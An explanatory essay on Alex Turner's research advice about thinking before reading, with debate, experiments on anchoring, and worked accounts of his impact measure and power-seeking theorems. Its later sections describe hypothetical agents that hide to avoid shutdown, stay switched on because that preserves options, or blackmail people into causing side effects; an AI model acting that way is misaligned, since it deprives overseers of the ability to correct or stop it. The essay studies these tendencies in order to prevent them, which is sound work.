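# Alex Turner's "How I do research" and the question of thinking before reading

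## What Turner's 2019 post recommends

*How I do research* is a short essay that Alex Turner posted as TurnTrout on 19 November 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Turner was then a doctoral student working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. He advises researchers to think about a problem alone before reading what others have written on it ("thinking first", for short). He also tells them to use concrete examples and drastic simplifications, put off the mathematics, and then look for flaws in the resulting idea.

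### The field and the author in 2019

Alignment was a young field when Turner wrote his post. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* describes the work as getting AI systems to understand human values and act in accordance with them. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) counted articles on a preprint server and on the Alignment Forum, a curated site for researchers in the area. The yearly total rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Some of that growth probably reflects the forum itself, which opened only in 2018, but the field was tiny beforehand. It also had no agreed division into subfields, and Kirchner and colleagues thought newcomers struggled to orient themselves.

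People already in the field didn't agree on much either. In the same month as Turner's post, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematical foundations of alignment, took questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He remarked that many people entering the field had "pretty different pictures of what the problem is", and wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think their direction misguided. A student who tried to read first in 2019 would have found several rival framings and no standard textbook.

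Turner assumes readers know some terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Designers tend to leave things out of it. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. An impact measure is a formula meant to penalise an AI for large unintended effects without designers having to list each one. Turner had already proposed one, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Instrumental convergence is the claim that some actions, such as staying switched on, help with most goals. A machine built to fetch coffee and a machine built to prove theorems both fail if someone unplugs them. Turner was starting to work on the mathematics of that claim in late 2019.

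Turner began his doctorate in the autumn of 2016 at Oregon State University in Corvallis, his affiliation in the bibliographic record *Alexander Matt Turner*. In early 2018 he still had a paid research position working on molecules. *Swimming Upstream* (Turner, 2018), which GreaterWrong dates to 3 June 2018, describes how he left that work. He wanted a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The application required a research proposal, and he had not yet read any results in AI safety. He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 29-page paper, picked the problem that interested him most, and had an idea after thinking for about twenty minutes.

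Because he knew so little, Turner thought that either someone had already had the idea or it had an obvious flaw. He tried to refute it, first by argument and then by coding experiments, but the experiments supported it. The center took him on, and he found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety.

The 2019 advice follows the same order of starting with a problem, thinking about it unaided, and then trying to refute the resulting ideas. The problem itself, however, came from a published paper, and Turner read a great deal in the meantime, working through textbooks on linear algebra, statistics, analysis, reinforcement learning and logic. When he recommends ignoring existing thinking, he means other people's attempts at the problem, not the tools for working on it.

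### The steps, in order

Turner wrote the post because someone had asked him how he worked. He begins with the disclaimer that he has learned a lot of mathematics over the past year and a half, but it is still not his comparative advantage. The habits he describes mostly apply to an earlier stage of research, before there is anything to prove.

Turner's first step is to find a problem. It can be one that is plausibly important to AI safety, as he thought low impact was, or a phenomenon that is "secretly confusing but not really explored", such as instrumental convergence. The second sort is easy to overlook because people can use an idea comfortably in conversation without being able to state when it holds. Turner later recalled that by 2019 only one paper had tried to formalise instrumental convergence, and only in a toy setting. For readers looking for a problem, he suggests corrigibility,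 which is roughly an AI system's openness to correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it.

Turner then stares at the problem on his own, ignoring existing thinking as much as possible, and asks what the problem is, what is confusing about it and what a solution would look like. He gives two reasons for doing this. Looking back, he believes the habit has protected him from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or answer one meets even when a better one exists. He also expects existing work to be confused and unhelpful, and thinks he can do better by thinking hard.

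These two reasons are independent. A reader can anchor on a good paper as easily as on a bad one, perhaps more easily, so the worry about anchoring would remain even if the field improved. The low opinion of existing work is a judgment about a particular literature at a particular time, and it can be wrong. Turner took that judgment quite far. He dismissed a philosophical debate about responsibility for outcomes without consulting the papers, and he calls literature reviews "just proxy signals of your having gained comprehension". On that view, a literature review is evidence of understanding, and someone who already understands the subject can do without one.

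While thinking, Turner keeps to concrete cases. He says that picturing vases helped him get a grip on low impact at first, but that the vase was "secretly a red herring". This is an odd endorsement of the habit, since his example misled him. He stays concrete because he thinks the field needs actual solutions, and he wants to see how the specification of a solution relates to the task at hand.

He also recommends assuming "a ridiculous amount of stuff" and then paring it down. For instance, a researcher might suppose that the AI's world has only a dozen possible situations and that the AI knows all of them perfectly. These assumptions are unrealistic, but if the problem remains in the small world, the size of the real world isn't what causes it. The researcher can then drop the assumptions one at a time to find out which of them mattered.

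Turner recommends reaching the philosophical insight before formalising, which means turning an informal concept into a mathematical definition. He warns that formalising too early produces "useless mathy sludge", a product of the researcher's own confusion. He worries that symbols look like progress. Someone with a muddled notion of impact can write down a formula for it and prove correct theorems about the wrong quantity. Once the insight is there, Turner expects the right mathematics to display it well. He leaves the judgement of when to formalise mostly to the researcher's taste, saying that the mathematics "has to sing".

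Turner also tells readers to forget about whether they have the license or background to solve the problem. He recalls that he was at first too fascinated to remember that he "wasn't allowed to solve it". In a later addition to the post, he writes that emotional trust in one's own ability to think seems important for any action that no authority figure has prescribed.

The last step is stress-testing, which is the main check on the earlier steps. Turner warns against becoming enamored with a solution once its outlines appear. The researcher therefore looks for situations where the insight does not apply or the solution fails, works out in depth why it fails, and repeats the process. Sometimes the failure shows that the problem was badly posed, and the researcher restates it.

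Turner is particularly wary of patches. Suppose an impact measure penalises a robot for every object it moves, and a critic points out that this would penalise the robot for opening a door. A patch adds an exception for doors. The formula now handles the critic's case, but the researcher hasn't learned why moving objects was a poor stand-in for impact. Turner compares this to software that merely passes its test cases. He wants "the state of mind that makes the right equation obvious", and he thinks good solutions in alignment have a recognisable compactness that heavily patched ones lack. Recognising it is again a matter of taste, though looking for counterexamples gives the researcher specific cases to judge.

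### Where Turner expects the advice to fail

Turner says thinking before reading is pretty reasonable in a field as young as alignment, but he "wouldn't expect this to be true at all" for physics or abstract algebra. Generations of researchers have already found the right definitions in those subjects, and a beginner who ignores them will spend years rediscovering a fraction of what an introductory textbook covers.

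He then extends the advice to any field that requires philosophy, where the researcher has to find the right formalisms instead of working from axioms. This criterion can conflict with the earlier one, that the field be young. Moral philosophy still has no agreed formalism for most of its central concepts, so a newcomer may skip its literature under the new criterion, even though people have had more than two thousand years to write something useful. Turner does not discuss the conflict, but his readiness to pass over the philosophers on responsibility suggests that he considered the lack of settled formalisms enough reason to skip the literature.

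Turner also makes an exception for people who lack the basics. He says it would be silly to think about logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, without knowing propositional logic, the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". He believes people rarely lack such basics without noticing, and that one sign of a gap is that all one's thoughts keep returning to the same kind of confusion about a formalism. He recommends finding only the missing piece, if necessary by asking on LessWrong or in a chat group for alignment researchers, and then getting back to work. Studying mathematics also helps, since it taught him what he did not know.

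The sign should alert someone who is stuck. It would be less useful to someone reasoning from a false premise that any specialist could have corrected, because that person wouldn't feel confused.

### MIRI's field guide

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* also told newcomers to think before they had finished reading, and it was circulating by mid-March 2019, eight months before Turner's post. Abram Demski posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, according to the forum's *Community* page, and MIRI's research team wrote it chiefly for MIRIx groups, local groups that met to work on alignment. That December, Sotala (2019) quoted the two texts together in *Under what circumstances is “don’t look at existing research” good advice?* as expressing a similar sentiment.

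The similarity is real. MIRI's researchers tell readers not to think of research as "study, then contribute". There will always be more to learn, they argue, and nobody can predict how much is enough, so a person who means to study first may hesitate forever or lean too heavily on authority. They propose a procedure in its place:

- Write a list of questions, concentrating on what feels confusing. Anyone with no questions should announce that they must know how to solve the whole problem, and explain the solution until they get stuck.
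- Pick the most interesting question and write down everything that might bear on it, without worrying at first whether the claims are true.
- Go back and sharpen the claims until each is definitely true or false, looking for the simplest cases that still confuse.

But MIRI's team has a different underlying argument from Turner's, one that never relies on the existing papers being bad. The team objects to readers absorbing information for its own sake when they should seek it because they need it to answer a question. That objection would also apply to a student of physics, whereas Turner himself says that his low opinion of the literature wouldn't extend to that field.

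Turner and MIRI therefore give different practical advice on reading. Turner ignores existing work as much as possible and looks for help when he gets stuck for lack of a tool. He never says when, if ever, to turn to other people's attempts at the same problem. MIRI's advice is to "let the questions themselves determine how often you need to go back" to papers and proofs. The team sees nothing inherently wrong with reading papers, even just for an overview, as long as readers keep track of what they personally do and don't know how to do. It also suggests that fewer than half of group meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, should center on existing material.

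Turner and MIRI's researchers both start informally in mathematics, but MIRI's researchers push towards formal statements sooner, as a way of finding out what a claim means. They also advise a listener to turn a speaker's informal arguments into proofs on the spot. Turner thinks formal mathematics should follow the insight, so he would probably write definitions later than a MIRIx group that followed its guide.

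Turner's post and the guide are most alike in their advice on criticism. In the guide, a listener holds off criticizing a half-formed idea and helps the speaker express it. Once there is a firm proposal, "it's open season" for criticism. Turner recommends the same order, but has one person both develop the idea and criticize it.

### The note of 2024

Turner now directs forum readers to his own website, where the copy of the post opens with a disclaimer that the forum copy lacks. He writes that, as of 2024, the post is "no longer an accurate representation of how I do research". He adds that he does not necessarily consider its examples "virtuous" ways to do research, but does not necessarily renounce them either. He gives no reasons. The text below the disclaimer is nearly the same as in 2019, with small changes of wording. For example, the vase was "secretly a red herring" and is now "actually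 misleading".

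## Whether to think before reading

Turner's two reasons for thinking first need different kinds of evidence. Psychologists have run experiments on whether reading anchors people. But whether existing work is confused depends on the literature in question, so somebody has to look at that literature to find out. Turner mostly didn't, though he had some indirect evidence. In a 2021 interview, he said he had seldom found he was repeating other people's work.

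That remark supports Turner less than it seems to, because a person who reads little will miss some of the overlaps, at least until a reviewer or a colleague points them out. He could also have missed a useful definition or counterexample in a paper on a related question, even if he never repeated anyone's work. Still, if good answers to his questions had been available in 2019, he would probably have come across more of them by 2021.

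### The "responsibility" example

*How I do research* contains one case that a reader can check. Turner asked whether "responsibility for outcomes" has a simple core concept and, without reading the philosophers, "nearly instantly concluded it didn't". He writes that "this was the right move".

Fifteen years earlier, two computer scientists had published a definition of degree of responsibility that fits on one line. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the usual test for a cause, which is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test breaks down when a committee elects someone 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so the test implies that none of the voters caused the victory. The two authors therefore allow some of the other votes to change first. Roughly, a voter is a cause of the result if some set of changes to the other votes would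 make that voter's own vote decisive. If k is the smallest number of changes that will do it, the voter's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause gets zero. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch sides before the count stands at 6–5 and one more switch would overturn it. So k is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote everyone in the majority is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of them has a responsibility of 1. In a 1001–0 vote the figure falls to 1/501.

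They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of the men knows which. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

This concept is simple and covers at least part of what the everyday word means. A short search would probably have found it. Turner expected philosophers to be wringing their hands, but this paper appeared in an AI research journal, so his low opinion of philosophers, even if deserved, was no evidence about the paper.

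But Chockler and Halpern don't claim to have found the core of responsibility. They leave out intentions and alternative actions by design, and say that moral questions seem to need both. In their example, Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but this doesn't settle whether he acted wrongly. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) builds on the same account of causation and has to define blameworthiness and intention separately. The degree of responsibility also depends on how someone models the problem. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, her responsibility for the breakage is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, and 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit.

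A word that needs several definitions and a modeller's judgement arguably has no simple core, so Turner's conclusion may well be right. The example gives weaker support to his method, because he couldn't have known without looking that somebody had already made one piece of the concept precise. The omission probably mattered little for AUP, which penalises changes in what an agent could achieve and never has to divide responsibility among several agents. It would have mattered more for a measure that did have to divide responsibility.

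### The answers to Sotala's question

In December 2019, Kaj Sotala asked when it is good advice to ignore existing research. He doubted that a field's age was enough to decide, because philosophy was an awkward case and even established sciences have open questions where a fresh look might help. He also had cranks in mind, and suggested that most fields have some intuitive assumption that amateurs tend to believe and that is wrong for reasons they are unlikely to work out alone.

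Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed with the advice in almost all cases, including in alignment. He agreed with MIRI's researchers that nobody should wait to learn all the background first. But he thought that newcomers have questions almost immediately, and that one of the first things they should do then is find and read the existing research, because other people have already done a lot of work they can use.

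Shah concedes that people who work from first principles gain an understanding that readers miss. They go down many paths that fail, and so learn why the accepted approach looks the way it does. Someone who reads first can't do this afterwards, because they already know the answer. Shah even says that someone whose only goal was to understand a subject as well as possible should never read existing research on it. But he thinks working everything out takes so long that it is almost never worthwhile.

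Shah also grants that a reader may accept a flawed technique when trying to build it themselves would have shown them the flaw. His remedy is to get good at identifying and questioning the assumptions in an argument. That may not be enough, since psychologists have found that examples can influence people without their noticing, and even when they try to resist. Shah's view of anchoring is therefore fairly close to Turner's. They differ mainly over how much time a person can spare and how useful the existing literature is.

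Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, would almost always think about the problem first, then read everything others have done on it, and then combine the two. She would skip the thinking only when the researcher has nothing to work with, for instance because they don't yet understand the question or lack data the answer depends on. She would occasionally skip the reading, if the researcher has solved the problem so definitively that there is nothing left to learn. That usually takes a clear test, such as a proof or a program that runs, and she warns against believing too quickly that one has an easy proof of a famous open problem.

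Kosoy says that how long to think before reading depends on how fast the researcher can realistically expect to progress and how far other people have probably got. If many talented people have worked on a problem for years, a newcomer should think long enough to see why it is hard, and usually not much longer. If few have tried, it makes sense to continue until stuck, which she defines as no longer believing that one will get unstuck soon. She recommends asking, after the reading, what the other researchers understood that one didn't and how they came to understand it.

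Turner's post leaves out the reading afterwards. Jan Kulveit, a researcher with a background in theoretical physics, thought this a common failing among rationalists and people in AI safety. He agreed with Kosoy's rule, and would extend it even to physics and mathematics. But he said that members of the community sometimes skip the reading, or give up when it is hard. When they do read, they may combine it badly with their own ideas, and partly credit themselves with discoveries that outsiders already know about. Kulveit thought the resulting culture could repel experts from other fields. He had felt the temptation himself at school, where he took pride in rederiving physics instead of remembering it. This worked until he reached the physics of about 1940, and then somewhat backfired.

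John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defended thinking first as preparation for study. As a first-year student he spent a month of winter break on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of logical conditions of a certain form. He knew it was NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a huge range of other hard problems. He didn't find one, but he thinks the month was probably his most valuable, hour for hour, for understanding complexity theory, because when he later studied the proofs he kept recognising things he had played with. Years afterwards, while building models of financial markets, he noticed a familiar-looking structure in one of them and read the standard economic theory of equilibrium. He had already derived most of it, along with some pieces that weren't in the textbooks.

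Wentworth's stories are good evidence that a failed attempt can make later reading easier. But he did the reading in both stories, and without it he could not have known which of his market results were new.

More recent advice from Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks), starts closer to the literature. In his 2025 series on the research process, he says that replicating and extending an existing paper can be a good starting point for choosing a problem, especially for someone without a mentor. Replicating a paper requires reading it first, but also checking it, which should catch some of the flaws that Shah worries about. This suits a field where a beginner can rerun an experiment, but it is less clear what replicating an argument about corrigibility would involve.

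A made-up example illustrates why Shah cares so much about the time that thinking first can waste. Suppose that solving a problem alone takes 80 hours, that reading a review article with the solution takes 4, and that the chance that such an article exists is one half. Someone who works alone until the problem is solved wastes 76 hours if the article exists and none if it doesn't, an average of 38 hours. Someone who spends an hour sketching an answer and then searches wastes at most that hour, not counting the search. Even if the chance of an article were only one in twenty, working alone until the problem is solved would waste 3.8 hours on average, probably more than a quick search would take.

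The calculation treats the solo hours as worthless once the article turns up, and Wentworth would deny that. It also assumes that an hour's sketch protects against anchoring about as well as two weeks alone. Nobody seems to have measured this for research, but there are experiments on easier tasks.

### Experiments on examples, lessons and language models

Design researchers study anchoring under the name "fixation". They typically give people a design problem, show some of them example solutions, and compare the ideas. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 such studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples, much as Turner would predict. Yet their ideas were also more novel on average, and the more closely people copied, the better their solutions tended to be. The benefits were larger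 when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon example helped most. To explain these results, Sio et al. propose that an example leads people to search a smaller area more deeply.

So anchoring is real, but it isn't always harmful. If the result carried over to research, a newcomer might do well to read one unusual paper before thinking and survey the standard approaches later. But it may not carry over, because a design task can have more than one good answer, while a researcher who searches deeply in the wrong area may find nothing. The experimenters also picked the examples, whereas a newcomer to alignment has to find the unusual paper without knowing the field.

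Education researchers have tested something closer to Wentworth's claim. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies containing 166 comparisons between students who tried to solve problems before a lesson and students who had the lesson first. The students who began with the problems learned moderately more. Kapur calls the approach productive failure, because students usually don't find the right method on their own but get more out of the lesson for having tried. He was not a neutral judge of the theory, since he developed it himself (*Those who fail productively are all the wiser*, 2021, a news report on the analysis).

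This is decent evidence for trying before studying, and it counts against Shah's advice to read first if the goal is to learn. It doesn't support skipping the studying, because every student in these comparisons got the lesson. The designers included it because students might never discover the correct concepts without it. The teachers also knew the answer and chose problems that would prepare students for it. With an open problem, there may be no lesson afterward, and the researcher may spend months on failed attempts that don't prepare them for anything.

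Language models have given psychologists a new way to vary the order, since an experimenter can choose when people get access to the model. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with arguments for a health claim, for instance that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own before they could open it. The first group's ideas overlapped more with the model's, scoring 0.90 against 0.65 on a measure of shared wording. The set-up guaranteed some of that gap, because the second group wrote their first three ideas before seeing any of the model's. The second group also finished with more ideas, 5.6 against 3.9, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers did not rate the quality of the ideas.

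A larger experiment did score the quality of the work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Each got seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Sessions lasted 10 or 30 minutes, and participants had access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the session, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

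| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, but among those given 30 minutes, the ones who began alone scored about a point higher. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but none of the differences between particular groups at 30 minutes was, so the advantage of starting alone is only a trend.

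The comparison between early and late access is the most relevant to Turner, because both groups spent the same amount of time without the chatbot. People with late access produced 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them in the longer sessions than in the short ones. For people with early access, the increase was only 0.28. They had 20 minutes to work alone after their access ended, but apparently made little use of that time. Zhi and colleagues suspect that these people had become anchored to their initial thoughts.

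Working alone also had a drawback. One-sidedness in the table is the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. Given 30 minutes, people with no chatbot wrote more one-sided essays than people who could consult it at the end, though both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight of the 48 people with late access had argued only against the offer before they could use the chatbot. They then added an average of about two arguments for the offer, which the chatbot had also given. Kosoy expects reading after thinking to provide this sort of correction, which a researcher who never does the reading will miss.

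However, none of these people thought first in quite the sense Turner means. Everyone had the documents from the start, and the people without a chatbot read them for themselves. The experiment is therefore more directly about whether to start with the papers or with a machine's summary of them. The scorers also used a fixed list of valid arguments, all of which a careful reader could draw from the documents, so participants could not have gained anything by suspecting, as Turner did, that the existing work was confused.

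## Toy examples and formal definitions in Turner's work

Turner mostly tried to define concepts, a task that none of the experiments on design examples or chatbots examined. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020) describes how he arrived at his impact measure and, a year later, at a theory of instrumental convergence. Problem relaxation means removing constraints from a problem until one can solve it, then putting them back.

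One of Turner's examples is computer chess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, first worked out a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power. No machine could run it, and good practical programs took decades longer. But someone who can't describe a chess program even assuming unlimited computing power doesn't yet know what a practical one should compute.

Turner suspects that newcomers to alignment often skip this stage, though he admits that he has never surveyed any. They list everything a safe AI would need, find that no idea meets all the requirements, and conclude that the work isn't for them. He advises them to take the simplest version of the problem that still confuses them and assume away much, but not all, of the difficulty.

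### The vase and the question of blame

Turner developed AUP after concluding that there could be no clean impact measure. In the spring of 2018, he had just posted the argument that convinced him of this, and he was about to spend a summer working on impact measures.

Suppose designers penalize a robot for its side effects, and some magical function lists every effect its actions will have. The designers still have to decide which effects to blame on the robot. If they penalize it for every broken vase, it does best by also preventing people from breaking vases, which could mean preventing them from doing much at all. Turner called such an agent "clingy". If they penalize it only for the vases it breaks itself, it can blackmail somebody else into breaking them.

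In an intermediate case, the robot might push a vase to the left, where a person can reach it, and the person might then decide to smash it. Turner tried increasingly elaborate rules for dividing the blame, each comparing what happened with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. He ended up more pessimistic, because he couldn't see how to separate manipulation from ordinary influence without difficult value judgments.

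### An hour at the whiteboard

Turner spent that summer on "lots and lots of reading". Then he went to a whiteboard in his university's library, determined to find either a solution or the exact reason there wasn't one. When he got there, he realised that he didn't know what impact was. He stared at the board for an hour and then started making assumptions.

Turner first assumed unlimited computing power, then a perfect model of the world. Neither helped, because even a robot that foresaw every effect on its surroundings would need some way to tell which effects mattered. When he next assumed a complete human utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how much people would value it, the answer was "almost trivially obvious".

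Turner first thought that a harmful impact is a drop in utility. That wasn't quite right, because people can lose something before they feel any worse off. Someone who drops their house keys down a drain is no less comfortable yet, but can no longer get into their house. He therefore counted a drop in the utility that people could still attain. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced AUP, he compares utility and attainable utility to the money someone has and the additional money they could make within a year.

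Then he had to put the constraint back, since nobody can write down the human utility function. He used a large range of goals in its place, and considered the agent's ability to achieve them instead of people's. The agent would be penalized for any change in that ability. A robot that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that requires an intact vase, so it would be penalized even though nobody has told it that people like vases.

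This also avoids the question of blame. If a person is going to break the vase whatever the robot does, then doing nothing leads to the same loss, and the robot isn't penalized for standing by. The robot is penalized if it talks the person into breaking the vase, because the loss then results from its action.

Turner says in a footnote that he "whitewashed" his reasoning a bit for the reader's convenience. His own equation confused him at first, and he kept trying to break it. It took him a few weeks to get a sense of why it worked, and a month or two to begin to understand what was going on. This doesn't quite fit his later advice to get the insight before the mathematics, because he had only part of the insight when he wrote the equation down and got the rest by studying it.

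### The penalty as a formula

The first version of AUP used every goal that a computer program could express, which no real agent could handle. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, cut this down to a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, which they generated at random. For each auxiliary function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that function as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

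PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

In a made-up example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and each route counts as a single action. The table gives the robot's Q-value for each of three auxiliary goals.

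| Action | Task reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Go straight through the vase | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Go around the vase | 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

SCALE is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. Going through the vase changes the values by 0, 5 and 1, so the penalty is 6, or 0.3 after scaling. Going around changes only the last value, by 1, so the penalty is 0.05 after scaling. With λ at 0.5, going through earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and going around earns 0.9 − 0.025 = 0.875, so the robot goes around. The routes tie when λ is 0.4, and at any lower value the robot breaks the vase.

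The detour incurs a small penalty for making the robot better at goal 3, which looks perverse. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because of cases like shutdown. Suppose a robot will be shut down in a minute unless it hides. Hiding would leave it far better able to pursue almost every goal than doing nothing, so if only losses were penalised, hiding would incur no penalty.

Turner and his coauthors tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In one of them, the quickest route to the goal permanently pushes a crate into a corner, and AUP agents took a longer route. Agents with a perfect model of their world, which could plan several steps ahead, avoided the side effects in all five worlds. A version that learned by trial and error without a model failed one of the five, the shutdown test, because it compared actions only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. As few as five random auxiliary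 functions were enough, so Turner could drop the assumption of a known human utility function with little loss of performance in these worlds.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still starts from the same penalty formula, but allows other scoring functions in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ automatically while the system runs.

### Why the vase misled him

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which Turner posted seven weeks before *How I do research*, helps explain his complaint about the vase in the later post. Turner came to think that impact depends on what someone can still get from the world, whereas the example of a broken vase suggests that it depends on how much the world has physically changed. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but nobody would have any reason to care. Being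 locked in a room matters a great deal to the person inside, even though it changes almost nothing physically.

The vase example doesn't distinguish these two ideas, because when the vase breaks, an object changes and its owner loses something. A researcher who considers only this example could settle on either idea and find it confirmed every time. The remedy is to add examples where the candidate definitions give different results. Turner gave himself three minutes to list cases that his old definition got wrong, and came up with about ten.

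In the same post, he says he had anchored on the wrong question. His first impact measure, from early 2018, treated impact as a change in what kind of thing an object is. That was his own idea, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where he had found the problem, also describes the danger as disruption of the environment. Thinking alone had not kept him from anchoring, though it is hard to say whether he had anchored on his reading or on his own first thought.

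### Why different goals favour the same actions

Turner couldn't fully explain why AUP worked so well. The auxiliary goals were random, so it wasn't obvious why preserving the agent's ability to achieve them should protect anything people care about. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Turner said he had some intuitions when he wrote the first paper (a dead agent, for example, can't achieve any goal) but no formal answer.

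He ran into the question again in the spring of 2019, while planning a series of posts to explain AUP. Someone who spends all their money on red dice gets closer to owning a great dice collection but further from becoming the world's best juggler, though the two goals seem unrelated. Turner asked himself why instrumental convergence happens at all. On a walk, he considered whether it might have no deeper explanation, but he didn't believe that.

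So he went back to a whiteboard and stopped trying to explain the general case. He drew a small world in which it seemed obvious to him that most agents would go one way, and tried to work out why. After half an hour, he remembered a paper his adviser had made him read for his qualifying exam. It described a world by the paths an agent can take through the future. Researchers more commonly work with policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. He told a friend he was about 80% sure he had the insight he needed. He then spent half a year proving everything he could about small worlds without randomness.

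### A world with five states

Turner worked with Markov decision processes, which describe a world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action. In his setup, rewards depend only on the state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent weighs later rewards. When γ is near 0, the agent cares only about the next step, and when it is near 1, the agent weighs later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

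To define power, Turner asked how well an agent starting in state s could do on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, because otherwise the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

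A world with five states is enough to show how this works. From the start, an agent can go to A, where it stays forever, or to a hub, H. From H it must go to B or C, where it also stays forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

An agent at A collects A's reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so POWER at A is 1/2. An agent at H can choose the better of B and C. The larger of their two random rewards averages 2/3, so POWER at H is 2/3.

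If the agent weighs the future fully, only the final state's reward matters. A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward, and B and C both lie beyond H, so going from the start to H is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. If the agent cares only about the next step, it compares the rewards at A and H, and each is higher half the time. For example, if the rewards are 0.6 at A, 0.2 at H, 0.9 at B and 0.1 at C, a short-sighted agent goes to A and a far-sighted one goes through H to B.

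In between, going to H is optimal when

R(A) < (1 − γ) × R(H) + γ × (the larger of R(B) and R(C))

R(A) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below the right-hand side equals the average of the right-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.9, going to H is optimal for 65% of reward functions.

If A stands for being switched off, most of these far-sighted agents do best by staying on, even though none of them has a survival instinct. Staying on gives an agent more places to end up. With nine final states beyond the hub, 9/10 of the agents would do best by staying on, but with only one, the share would be exactly half at every discount rate. Simplifying the world that far would remove the tendency to be explained, which is the difficulty Turner wants researchers to keep.

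### From small worlds to theorems

The numbers above depend on uniform rewards, but a more general argument does not. Any three different rewards, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six orders. The highest reward lands on A in two of them and on B or C, which are beyond H, in the other four. Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping it with B's makes it optimal to go to H. So for any three different rewards, going to H is optimal in at least as many orders as going to A.

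Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed this swapping argument into a general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they revised until a major machine learning conference published it in 2021. One of their results, which holds at every discount rate, is that if the paths after one action contain an exact copy of the paths after the other, the action with more paths tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. The five-state world doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can settle in A after one step but needs two steps to settle in B or C.

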